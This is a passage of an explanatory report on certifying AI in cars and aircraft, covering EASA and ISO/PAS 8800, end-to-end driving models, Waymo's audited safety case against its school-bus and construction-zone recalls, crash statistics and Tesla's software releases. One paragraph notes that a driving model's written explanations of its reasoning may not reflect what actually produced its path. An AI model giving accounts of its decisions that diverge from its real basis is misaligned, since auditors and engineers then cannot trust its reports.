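EASA is preparing rules that companies could probably meet by following this standard. EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how they work with people. Level 0 systems do background analysis, level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act alongside a person who oversees them, and level 3 systems may act with little or no human intervention. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist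 or work with people, so it doesn't cover level 3, the closest match for a robotaxi. Comments closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

EASA's guidance is more advanced than its rules. In June 2026 it published a proposed new edition of its concept paper, which added level 3 and reinforcement learning. EASA accepts that written requirements may never fully describe how a learned system behaves, and it wants companies to monitor their systems for declining performance after approval. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, as the case of Uber's test operator had shown.

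American work seems no more settled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project that ended in 2024, found that it was still uncertain how to certify machine-learning systems in aircraft with confidence.

### ISO/PAS 8800 for cars

The car industry published first, when ISO released *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in the safety-related electronics of mass-produced vehicles, and deals with wrong outputs as well as design errors and hardware faults. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

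| | ARP6983 / ED-324 | EASA's first proposal | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest known status in 2026 | Draft, due 31 December | Comments closed, replies pending in September | Published in 2024, under revision |
| What it covers | Frozen models trained on labelled examples | AI that assists people or works with them | AI in safety-related vehicle electronics, mainly machine learning |
| Limit on how critical the function may be | Software level C | Set by the human's role, below level 3 | None in the published scope |
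| Role | Expected way to meet EASA's rules | Regulator's specifications, if adopted | Voluntary |

A car company can therefore apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a function that the aviation draft would exclude. This may be reasonable, because a car can often stop when something goes wrong. But the specification lets the company decide what counts as good evidence for its own network, and an auditor may have little to compare that evidence with.

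ISO is developing more detailed guidance. It marked the specification for revision in February 2026, and in October it registered two parts of a full international standard, one for definitions and concepts and one for general requirements. Both parts are at the very start of development. In June, ISO also began work on a separate report about applying the specification to particular uses in cars. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes ways to test such systems but contains no mandatory requirements. It is too early to know whether any of these documents reduces failures.

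### End-to-end models

All these methods are easier to apply when a system has separate parts. For example, a monitor can check what passes between the detector and the planner. Some developers instead train a single large network, called an end-to-end model, to drive from camera images. The simplest of these models have no boundary between detector and planner for a monitor to check.

Salay and colleagues advised against allowing a single neural network to handle the whole driving task under ISO 26262. A trained network may contain groups of neurons that seem to detect lanes or cars, but nobody designed them, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. An assessor who had understood one version might have to start again with the next.

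Part of the industry has moved towards end-to-end models. Wayve, a British company, trained one network for the whole driving task, and Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design. Executives at Tesla and Waymo have each defended their own company's design. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that separate modules had been "so much easier to debug" but that human values had proved hard to write down as code (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks because even the best models "still hallucinate" (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

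Guan and colleagues found that many recent end-to-end models still produce maps, lists of objects or predictions along the way. "End-to-end" now often means that engineers train all the parts together to drive well. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange long lists of numbers that have no fixed human meaning. The model also outputs recognisable objects and road features, which other software uses to check the proposed path.

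A monitor can also use such outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) connected a separate safety layer to TransFuser++, an end-to-end research model not designed for this purpose. The safety layer could still receive the model's detected obstacles and estimated lanes. The design excludes information calculated after the output being checked, because one check could then depend on the results of earlier checks.

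A correct list of objects doesn't prove that the planner used it. A model could output a cyclist's exact position and still plan a path through the cyclist if its planner works from other internal signals. Guan and colleagues make this point about intermediate outputs in general, and add that when engineers train the whole system together, it is hard to tell which part caused a failure.

NVIDIA's driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, writes an explanation of its reasoning along with each path. NVIDIA suggests that engineers can use the explanation to tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. Guan and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect what actually produced the path. If an explanation gives a cyclist as the reason for a path, an auditor could test this by removing the cyclist from a simulated scene. If the path stays the same, the cyclist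 was probably not the reason for it.

#### Safety cases without separate parts

Another response is to trace from hazards to the model's behaviour instead of through its internals. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, did this for SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images and can also follow instructions in ordinary language. They listed five functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as changing lanes and reversing. For each situation, they asked what would happen if a function failed. They then argued, in separate branches of the safety case, that SimLingo refuses an instruction to reverse when reversing would be dangerous and that it obeys safe instructions.

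An assessor can follow this argument without knowing anything about the network's neurons. This resembles aviation's rule that testers should work from requirements rather than code. But the SimLingo case applies only to a simulator, and nine situations are a very small part of driving. An end-to-end model also has no equivalent of DO-178C's coverage analysis to reveal behaviour that nobody has tested.

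In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen (2025) tries to reduce that weakness by including counterarguments. Each claim about an end-to-end system is linked to its evidence and to reasons it might be false, and the argument continues after the car is on the road. An engineer might record "the simulator's rain is unrealistic" against a claim about wet roads, and would then have to answer that objection. The method helps with doubts that somebody has thought of.

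Because there is so little to inspect inside the model, the quality of the tests matters more. The cheapest method replays a recorded drive and measures how closely the model's path matches the human driver's, but this can be badly misleading. Suppose the model steers 20 centimetres too far left every second. In a replay, the recording puts the car back in the right place each time, so every error looks small. On the road, the errors add up, and the car is a metre off after five seconds and may be in the next lane. A replay also penalises a model for safely passing an obstacle on the opposite side from the human driver.

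In a closed-loop test, the model's own steering determines what it sees next, and in the better simulators other traffic reacts. Guan and colleagues consider this stronger evidence, but its strength depends on how realistic the simulator is. They found no single test that combined real sensor data, reactive traffic and good coverage of rare events, so they recommend using several. They also found that most published evidence for end-to-end driving consists of benchmark scores and includes few formal guarantees.

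Updates are also hard to certify. When engineers change one conventional module, they can trace which requirements the change affects and repeat the tests for those requirements. Retraining an end-to-end model can change its behaviour in any situation, so a fix for roadworks might make it worse at roundabouts. The company would have to repeat the whole set of tests for each new version, or show that a smaller set is enough.

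## Waymo's audited safety case and its road record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, offers the best available chance to compare process evidence with outcome evidence. It has a written safety case, an outside company has audited how Waymo manages that case, and its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But they have also passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes. Most of the school bus incidents that federal investigators identified happened after Waymo installed its fix.

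### How the safety case is built

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo constructs its safety case but does not present the case itself, so outsiders can judge the method but not the results.

The safety case's top claim is that Waymo's driverless taxi service poses no unreasonable risk. The claim covers the whole service, including dispatching and the staff who advise cars remotely, but not test drives with a person at the wheel. The wording comes from ISO 26262, which defines unreasonable risk as risk that society would judge unacceptable. That definition sets no numerical limit, so Waymo has to choose its own.

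Waymo divides hazards into three overlapping groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by a sensor's placement. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from other parts of running the service, such as a malicious stranger getting into a car.

For each group, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, which pair a measurement with a target. Its criteria for driving behaviour have to cover five dimensions between them:

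- how badly the hazard could hurt someone
- whether Waymo's car or another road user started the dangerous situation
- whether the car is obeying traffic law, staying out of danger or escaping a likely collision
- whether the driving system is working normally or has a fault
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to averages

The last item matters because a fleet can have an excellent average and still handle one situation badly, as later happened with school buses.

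The claim under each criterion has two supporting claims, that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. For example, Waymo tests how well its system avoids collisions that other road users are about to cause. In each group of scenarios, the system must do at least as well as NIEON, a computer model of an attentive human driver. To support the first supporting claim, Waymo must explain why NIEON is a fair yardstick. For the second, it must show that the tests are realistic and cover enough situations. This method provides no evidence about dangers that Waymo's car creates or about driving with a broken sensor, so other methods have to cover those.

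Waymo records each argument in a table, with links to its internal evidence. To guard against wishful thinking, one column lists the limits of the evidence and another gives alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. Favarò and colleagues added these columns partly in response to Nancy Leveson, who shared Van Eikema Hommes's worry about one-sided safety cases.

Before a launch, reviewers compare the measurements with the targets and add their own judgement. A missed target delays approval. After the launch, Waymo monitors the cars to see whether the predictions hold.

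Everyone who reviews the safety case in this scheme works for Waymo. A team led by certified safety experts writes it, separately from the people who developed the test methods. Specialists, including those responsible for each method, check that the team has described their work correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that a well-made argument may reflect good writing rather than a good driving system.

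### What TÜV SÜD audited

In late 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had completed two audits over several months. One examined how Waymo manages its safety case. The auditors read its policies, from writing a claim and finding evidence to running the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. They compared what they found with two documents:

- a best practice for assessing safety cases from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group
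- ISO 15026-2, an international standard for the structure and contents of assurance cases, of which a safety case is one kind

The other audit covered remote assistance. When a Waymo car encounters something unusual, it can request information from a person, but the car's system keeps control of the driving. TÜV SÜD examined the training and working practices, spent several days observing the operation, and compared it with another AVSC best practice.

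Waymo passed both audits. Waymo does not say in its published account that TÜV SÜD tested whether the cars were safe, and it describes no test drives, repeated simulations or check of the crash figures.

For the collision-avoidance tests, an auditor of the process can confirm that Waymo wrote down its criterion, justified it, attached evidence and had the right people review it. To find out whether the car does as well as an attentive driver, the auditor would have to rerun some of the tests. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, described the audit as verifying the company's "methods and processes", which is accurate but easy to mistake for a judgment of how well the car drives.

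No regulator ordered the audits, so TÜV SÜD presumably had the usual incentive to please its client. The Gujarat experiment measured this problem, and prosecutors allege that it also occurred at Brumadinho. Nothing suggests that it affected TÜV SÜD's findings about Waymo.

### The audits and the failures side by side

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives software that can make cars pass stopped school buses |
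| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens a school bus investigation |
| Late 2025, after that date | Waymo announces the two completed audits |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes installing a fix |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a school bus in Austin after a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Cars enter closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix in six separate events |
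| 20 April 2026 | A car slows for a flooded road but doesn't stop |
| 6 May 2026 | Waymo files a recall over flooded roads, covering 3,791 vehicles |
| 18 May 2026 | Seven cars enter freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day |
| 2 July 2026 | Waymo files a recall over construction zones, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the school bus fix worked |

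#### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo's cars also had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features did not conflict with the stopping rule until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on.

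As with MCAS, a change to one part of the system had made a seemingly safe function dangerous. A test with a simulated bus that kept its stop arm out for a minute might have exposed Waymo's fault, because any car that moved during that minute would have failed. Waymo's report to NHTSA does not explain why its pre-release tests missed the problem.

In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's own monitoring detected the error. Engineers found the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more common, and a safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October. The last car received the fix eight weeks after the first event. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

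NHTSA opened the first investigation because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). So people outside the company knew of a problem before Waymo announced its audits.

The violations continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

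This fault differed from the one in the recall. The car had stopped and waited until a person told it, in effect, that it could go. The November update could have worked as Waymo intended and still had no effect on this kind of error.

The Austin school district had documented 23 incidents by late January, according to Education Week (2026). School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were arriving at or leaving school. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) later reported 19 incidents in Austin instead, and six in Atlanta.

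In its November 2026 notice, NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The agency is investigating whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre reports that Waymo replied that it has received no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

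#### Construction zones and flooded roads

The Phoenix cars drove past signs closing the freeway ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of and responded to closures. A month later, the seven Bay Area cars drove between cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the system failed to recognise the construction zone, or it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The second reason resembles the school bus fault, in which the car also followed one sensible rule at the expense of a more important one.

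The recall covers software going back to March 2022, and this time Waymo didn't blame a recent update. The weakness may therefore have existed for years before enough cars encountered the kind of roadworks that exposed it.

The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June. News reports put the wider return a month later. Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported it on 29 July, and Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) lists Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

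In the flooded-road case, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, but kept driving at a lower speed. Waymo began restricting service the same day in places and weather where floods were likely. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### What this sequence can show about audits

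As far as the published account shows, nobody asked TÜV SÜD to check whether the cars stopped for school buses or recognised roadworks, so it would be unfair to conclude that it did a bad job. But the failures show that a company can pass an audit of its safety processes and still put cars on the road that behave dangerously. A regulator shouldn't accept such an audit as evidence that a car handles any particular situation.

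This sequence of events doesn't show whether the audits helped, because there is no unaudited version of Waymo to compare it with. Without the processes that the auditors checked, the company might have had more failures or taken longer to notice them. Some of its processes clearly worked. Monitoring caught the first school bus event, and Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents.

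The wrong answer in Austin is closest to what TÜV SÜD examined, since one of the audits covered remote assistance. But a single mistake doesn't prove that the programme was badly run. If assistants answered 10,000 questions about school buses in a year and got 99.9% right, they would still give ten wrong answers, any of which could send a car past children. An auditor would need the real error rate to judge the programme.

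An auditor could estimate it by choosing recorded questions at random and having other people answer them, as the researchers in Gujarat repeated pollution measurements. The auditor could also ask why one person's "no" was enough to release the car. If two assistants each answered one question in 1,000 wrongly, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on one question in a million. In practice, both would be looking at the same unclear picture, so the improvement would be smaller.

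The failures have also influenced federal policy. NHTSA now plans tests of specific driving behaviours, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers

According to Waymo's latest comparison, which runs through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports the distance as 271 million miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes.

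An earlier release from Waymo, which covers 170.7 million miles to December 2025, allows a closer look:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | 92% | 77–98% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | 83% | 77–87% |
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% | 78–85% |

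The intervals are rough calculations from the published rates and differences, with the human rate taken as exact. The interval for serious crashes is wide because Waymo had only about three, where human drivers would have had about 38, but even the lower end of that interval is a very large improvement.

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them, which helps explain why Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies so much by crash type. Waymo had 10 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 262 that human drivers would have had. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 57 and 102. A car can avoid running a red light, but it can't do much to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind while it is stopped.

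*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a study by the company's researchers, had already found the same pattern over 56.7 million miles. It estimated a 96% reduction in intersection injury crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 87 to 99%.

#### How the human benchmark is made

Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then makes two adjustments that raise or lower this rate.

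One adjustment accounts for where Waymo drives. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is five crashes per million miles (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1). This adjustment can matter a great deal, because the human benchmark is 7.47 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and only 1.98 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are much closer, at 0.77 and 0.58.

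The other adjustment raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.90 to about 2.65, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 73%, down from 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

#### Criticisms and replies

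Waymo can be criticized for evaluating its own safety. It responds that companies must report these crashes to NHTSA, and that it publishes the report numbers so that other researchers can repeat the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

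The IIHS study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 82%. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. But Waymo had driven only 10.7 million miles there by the end of 2025, and fewer during the study period, so the Austin result may be due to chance. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) is more sceptical of the study and notes that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers.

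Another limit of the data, according to Quartz (2026), is that Waymo drives only on city roads it has already mapped. The benchmark partly accounts for this by using human crashes from the same areas, but it can't show how Waymo would perform elsewhere. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison of injury rates. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be injured, so Waymo would have fewer injuries per mile even if it crashed as often. This probably exaggerates the reduction in injuries somewhat, but it can't explain most of it. Waymo also had 83% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed and 92% fewer crashes that injured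 pedestrians, and neither figure depends much on whether anyone was riding in the Waymo.

The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent, but a low standard for judging whether a particular crash was acceptable. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). A careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might have slowed down earlier. Waymo's safety case compares its cars with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the road. That is a better way to judge such crashes than comparing crash rates, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

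Finally, many failures don't cause crashes. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today (2026) notes that such delays rarely appear in the data Waymo must report. The school bus violations caused no collisions either, so the crash rate doesn't reflect them.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Injury crash rates become reliable fairly quickly because injuries are common, but deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive before its death rate was reliable.

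Suppose people die at a steady rate of *r* per mile, and each death is independent of the others. The chance of no deaths in *m* miles is then:

chance of no deaths = e^(−*rm*)

To be 95% confident that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, this chance has to be at most 5% for a fleet that is exactly as deadly as they are. That happens when *rm* reaches 3.0, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So the fleet needs to drive about 3 divided by the human death rate. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives:

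3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

Any deaths push the requirement up:

| Deaths in the fleet's crashes | Miles needed for the same confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

These distances are only enough to show that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, before its rate could be measured to within 20%.

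Waymo was close to the zero-death threshold of 275 million miles at the end of June 2026. It reported driving more than 4 million miles a week early in the year. At that pace, it would have passed the threshold in early July and reached about 360 million miles by the start of December.

This doesn't show that Waymo has passed RAND's test. The human rate includes deaths in which the other driver was at fault, so a fair count for Waymo has to include them too. Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, and of the three or so crashes in that group up to December 2025, anywhere from zero to three could have been fatal. The national death rate also covers rural roads and freeways. If human drivers on Waymo's streets have half that rate, a fleet with no deaths would need to drive 550 million miles to pass.

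A deeper problem with the assumption of independence is that all of Waymo's cars run similar software, so they can make the same mistake. Seven of them entered the same kind of construction zone on a single day. One human driver's mistake, by contrast, doesn't make other drivers more likely to make it. A rare software fault could kill nobody for 300 million miles and then cause several crashes in a week.

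### Why a software change weakens the earlier evidence

The formula also assumes that the system being measured stays the same. A fleet's total combines miles driven by many versions of the software, but only the latest version will drive the next mile. Waymo now uses a sixth generation of its driving system alongside the fifth, so some of the older evidence also comes from different hardware.

For example, Waymo's cars had driven far more than 56 million miles without showing the school bus fault before the August 2025 release introduced it. Those miles were accurate evidence about the old software, but they couldn't have revealed a fault in the new version.

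A strict regulator might respond by counting only the miles since the last major change, but these would rarely be enough to judge the death rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. Even at the faster pace of early 2026, Waymo would drive only about 36 million miles in that time. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 68% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet twice as deadly would have a 46% chance. Reaching 275 million miles on one version would take well over a year, during which Waymo couldn't make any major improvements.

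Discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict, though. If a release changes only how the car handles roundabouts, most of what Waymo has learned about its driving at traffic lights still applies. But as with retrained end-to-end models, it is hard to tell what a release has changed. The August release, for example, altered predictions about other road users, but the failure was in how long a car waited for a bus.

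Injury crashes are more useful for watching a new version. At 0.71 per million miles, Waymo would expect about 11 in four weeks of driving. An update that doubled the rate would raise that to about 23, a large enough difference to notice. Smaller changes would take longer to detect, and people would already have been hurt by then. An update that makes cars pass school buses might not change the injury rate until one of them hits a child, so Waymo also has to test that situation before each release and count violations afterwards.

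## Tesla and the speed of software releases

A software update introduced Waymo's school bus fault, and Tesla updates far more cars. Tesla sends new driving software over the internet to customers' cars. In the United States, one update can spread a fault to thousands of cars overnight, and another can remove it almost as fast. In the Netherlands, Tesla and the vehicle authority spent more than 18 months testing a similar product before customers could use it.

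Tesla has two kinds of driving software in service. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does most of the driving, but a driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla's robotaxis in Texas use an automated driving system (ADS) and have no such driver.

A good safety record with a driver supervising is poor evidence of how safe the same software would be without one. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver corrects 99 out of 100. The car crashes once in a million miles, but without the driver it would crash a hundred times as often. If the software improves to make a tenth as many mistakes, but drivers get bored and correct only 90% of them, the crash rate stays at one in a million miles.

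### What customers find that testers don't

Tesla typically releases new versions of its software every few weeks or months, and no American authority has to approve them first. The check most visible to outsiders is staging, in which Tesla sends a version to a limited group of cars before the rest.

How much staging helps depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault appears once in 1,000 hours of driving. A hundred test cars, each driving eight hours a day, would have a 98% chance of encountering it within five days, so a week of testing would probably find it before any customer did. If the fault appears once in 100,000 hours, the same test cars would need about a year to have a 95% chance of encountering it, while 12,000 customers each driving an hour a day would need 25 days.

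There is a real argument for early release, because customers find rare faults much sooner than a company's own testers can. But the customers and everyone else on the road take the risk, and the argument doesn't justify releasing a fault that a week of testing would have caught.

### Version 10.3

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of what it then called FSD Beta to its early-access group. The next morning, customers began reporting false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking, according to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*. The software could calculate a negative speed for an object when other vehicles were nearby, and this sometimes triggered the emergency brakes.

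Claims Journal (2021) reported that Tesla uninstalled the version and then sent out a corrected one. The recall covered 11,704 cars and began on 25 October, according to Justia's *TESLA MODEL Y 2021*, which gives a slightly higher count. Tesla therefore withdrew the bad version within about a day and began replacing it within two.

Both sides of the debate can cite this episode. ISO 26262 grades unintended hard braking on a motorway as ASIL D, and Tesla released software with that fault to customers on a weekend. The reports came so quickly that the fault can't have been very rare, and a few days of testing in ordinary traffic would probably have exposed it. But few carmakers in 2021 could have removed a braking fault from nearly 12,000 cars without garage visits.

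Fast repair is only useful once the company accepts that something is wrong. Software that Tesla first released in 2020 let cars roll through some all-way stops without stopping completely. This was a deliberate feature, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, and Tesla did not remove it until February 2022. Tesla had issued a recall the day after its second meeting with NHTSA, as Consumer Reports noted. It knew of no crashes caused by the feature. As with MCAS, checks on the code would not have caught the problem, but an outside reviewer who compared the feature with traffic law might have.

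### Recalls and investigations of the supervised system

Under American law, a manufacturer that uses an over-the-air update to fix a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice, according to an NHTSA statement quoted by InsideEVs. The company may send the fix first, so the notice causes little delay, and the public gets a record.

The recalls then grew larger. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because FSD Beta could break traffic rules at intersections. In December 2023, it recalled about two million over weak safeguards against drivers misusing Autopilot, its simpler assistance system. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the December fix was good enough, much as it later did with Waymo's school bus fix.

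NHTSA then opened two investigations of FSD itself. The first began in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, and covered about 2.4 million cars. The second began a year later and covered 2.88 million cars, over running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the reports, a car had entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle.

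These counts don't give a crash rate because they leave out the miles driven and the crashes that drivers prevented. FSD also doesn't necessarily cause every crash that happens while it is running. In one fatal crash, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). But six similar crashes at red lights are enough reason to test that situation, whatever the overall rate.

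### Driverless Teslas and the Cybercab

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of cars at about 1,000 and says investigators will examine matters including the process and technical data Tesla used to certify the car.

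Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab complies with every applicable federal standard, but which standards apply is in dispute. According to DaSilva's *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (2026), Tesla maintains that the rules on manual controls don't apply to a car without them. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA is rewriting several of these standards, including those for brake pedals and mirrors, but that the old ones stay in force until it finishes.

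This check of process evidence happens after launch, and it mostly doesn't cover how the car drives. The existing federal standards don't test whether an ADS can recognise a pedestrian or obey a traffic light. Tesla could therefore win the argument about pedals without anyone in government having examined the driving software, or lose it even if the software drives very well.

In a separate complaint, a petitioner sent NHTSA three videos and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and the speeding is so far only an allegation.

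### What the Dutch authority required

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. Parts of the system fell outside existing European rules, including hands-off driving beyond motorways and some behaviour of its end-to-end software. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains that Tesla therefore had to show that the system was at least as safe as one that met the rules.

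The joint test programme began about 18 months before the final review. In November 2025 Tesla announced that the RDW had committed to a decision in February and asked its customers to thank the agency. The RDW replied that Tesla was expected to demonstrate compliance in February, and asked people to stop contacting its customer service. The approval came about two months after that target.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes the evidence:

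- more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather
- more than 1,000 test runs of the RDW's own
- data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system
- a comparison with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but did not have it

RDW staff also checked how Tesla had collected its data and reviewed its statistical analysis. The Next Web (2026) reported more than 400 compliance requirements. This review was much closer to what an aviation authority does than anything Tesla faced in the United States, although the RDW doesn't seem to have required anything like DO-178C's line-by-line trace.

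The comparison group was well chosen. A new Tesla with automatic emergency braking is already safer than the average car, so comparing FSD with the average car would credit FSD with safety that comes from other equipment. But 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) is too little driving to show whether the system prevents deaths, though it could reveal frequent mistakes. At the American rate of about one death per hundred million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.01 deaths over that distance.

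The RDW also softened its conclusion. At the time of the approval, it wrote that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June, it claimed only that the system was "at least as safe", which was all the law required.

#### The dispute over Tesla's data

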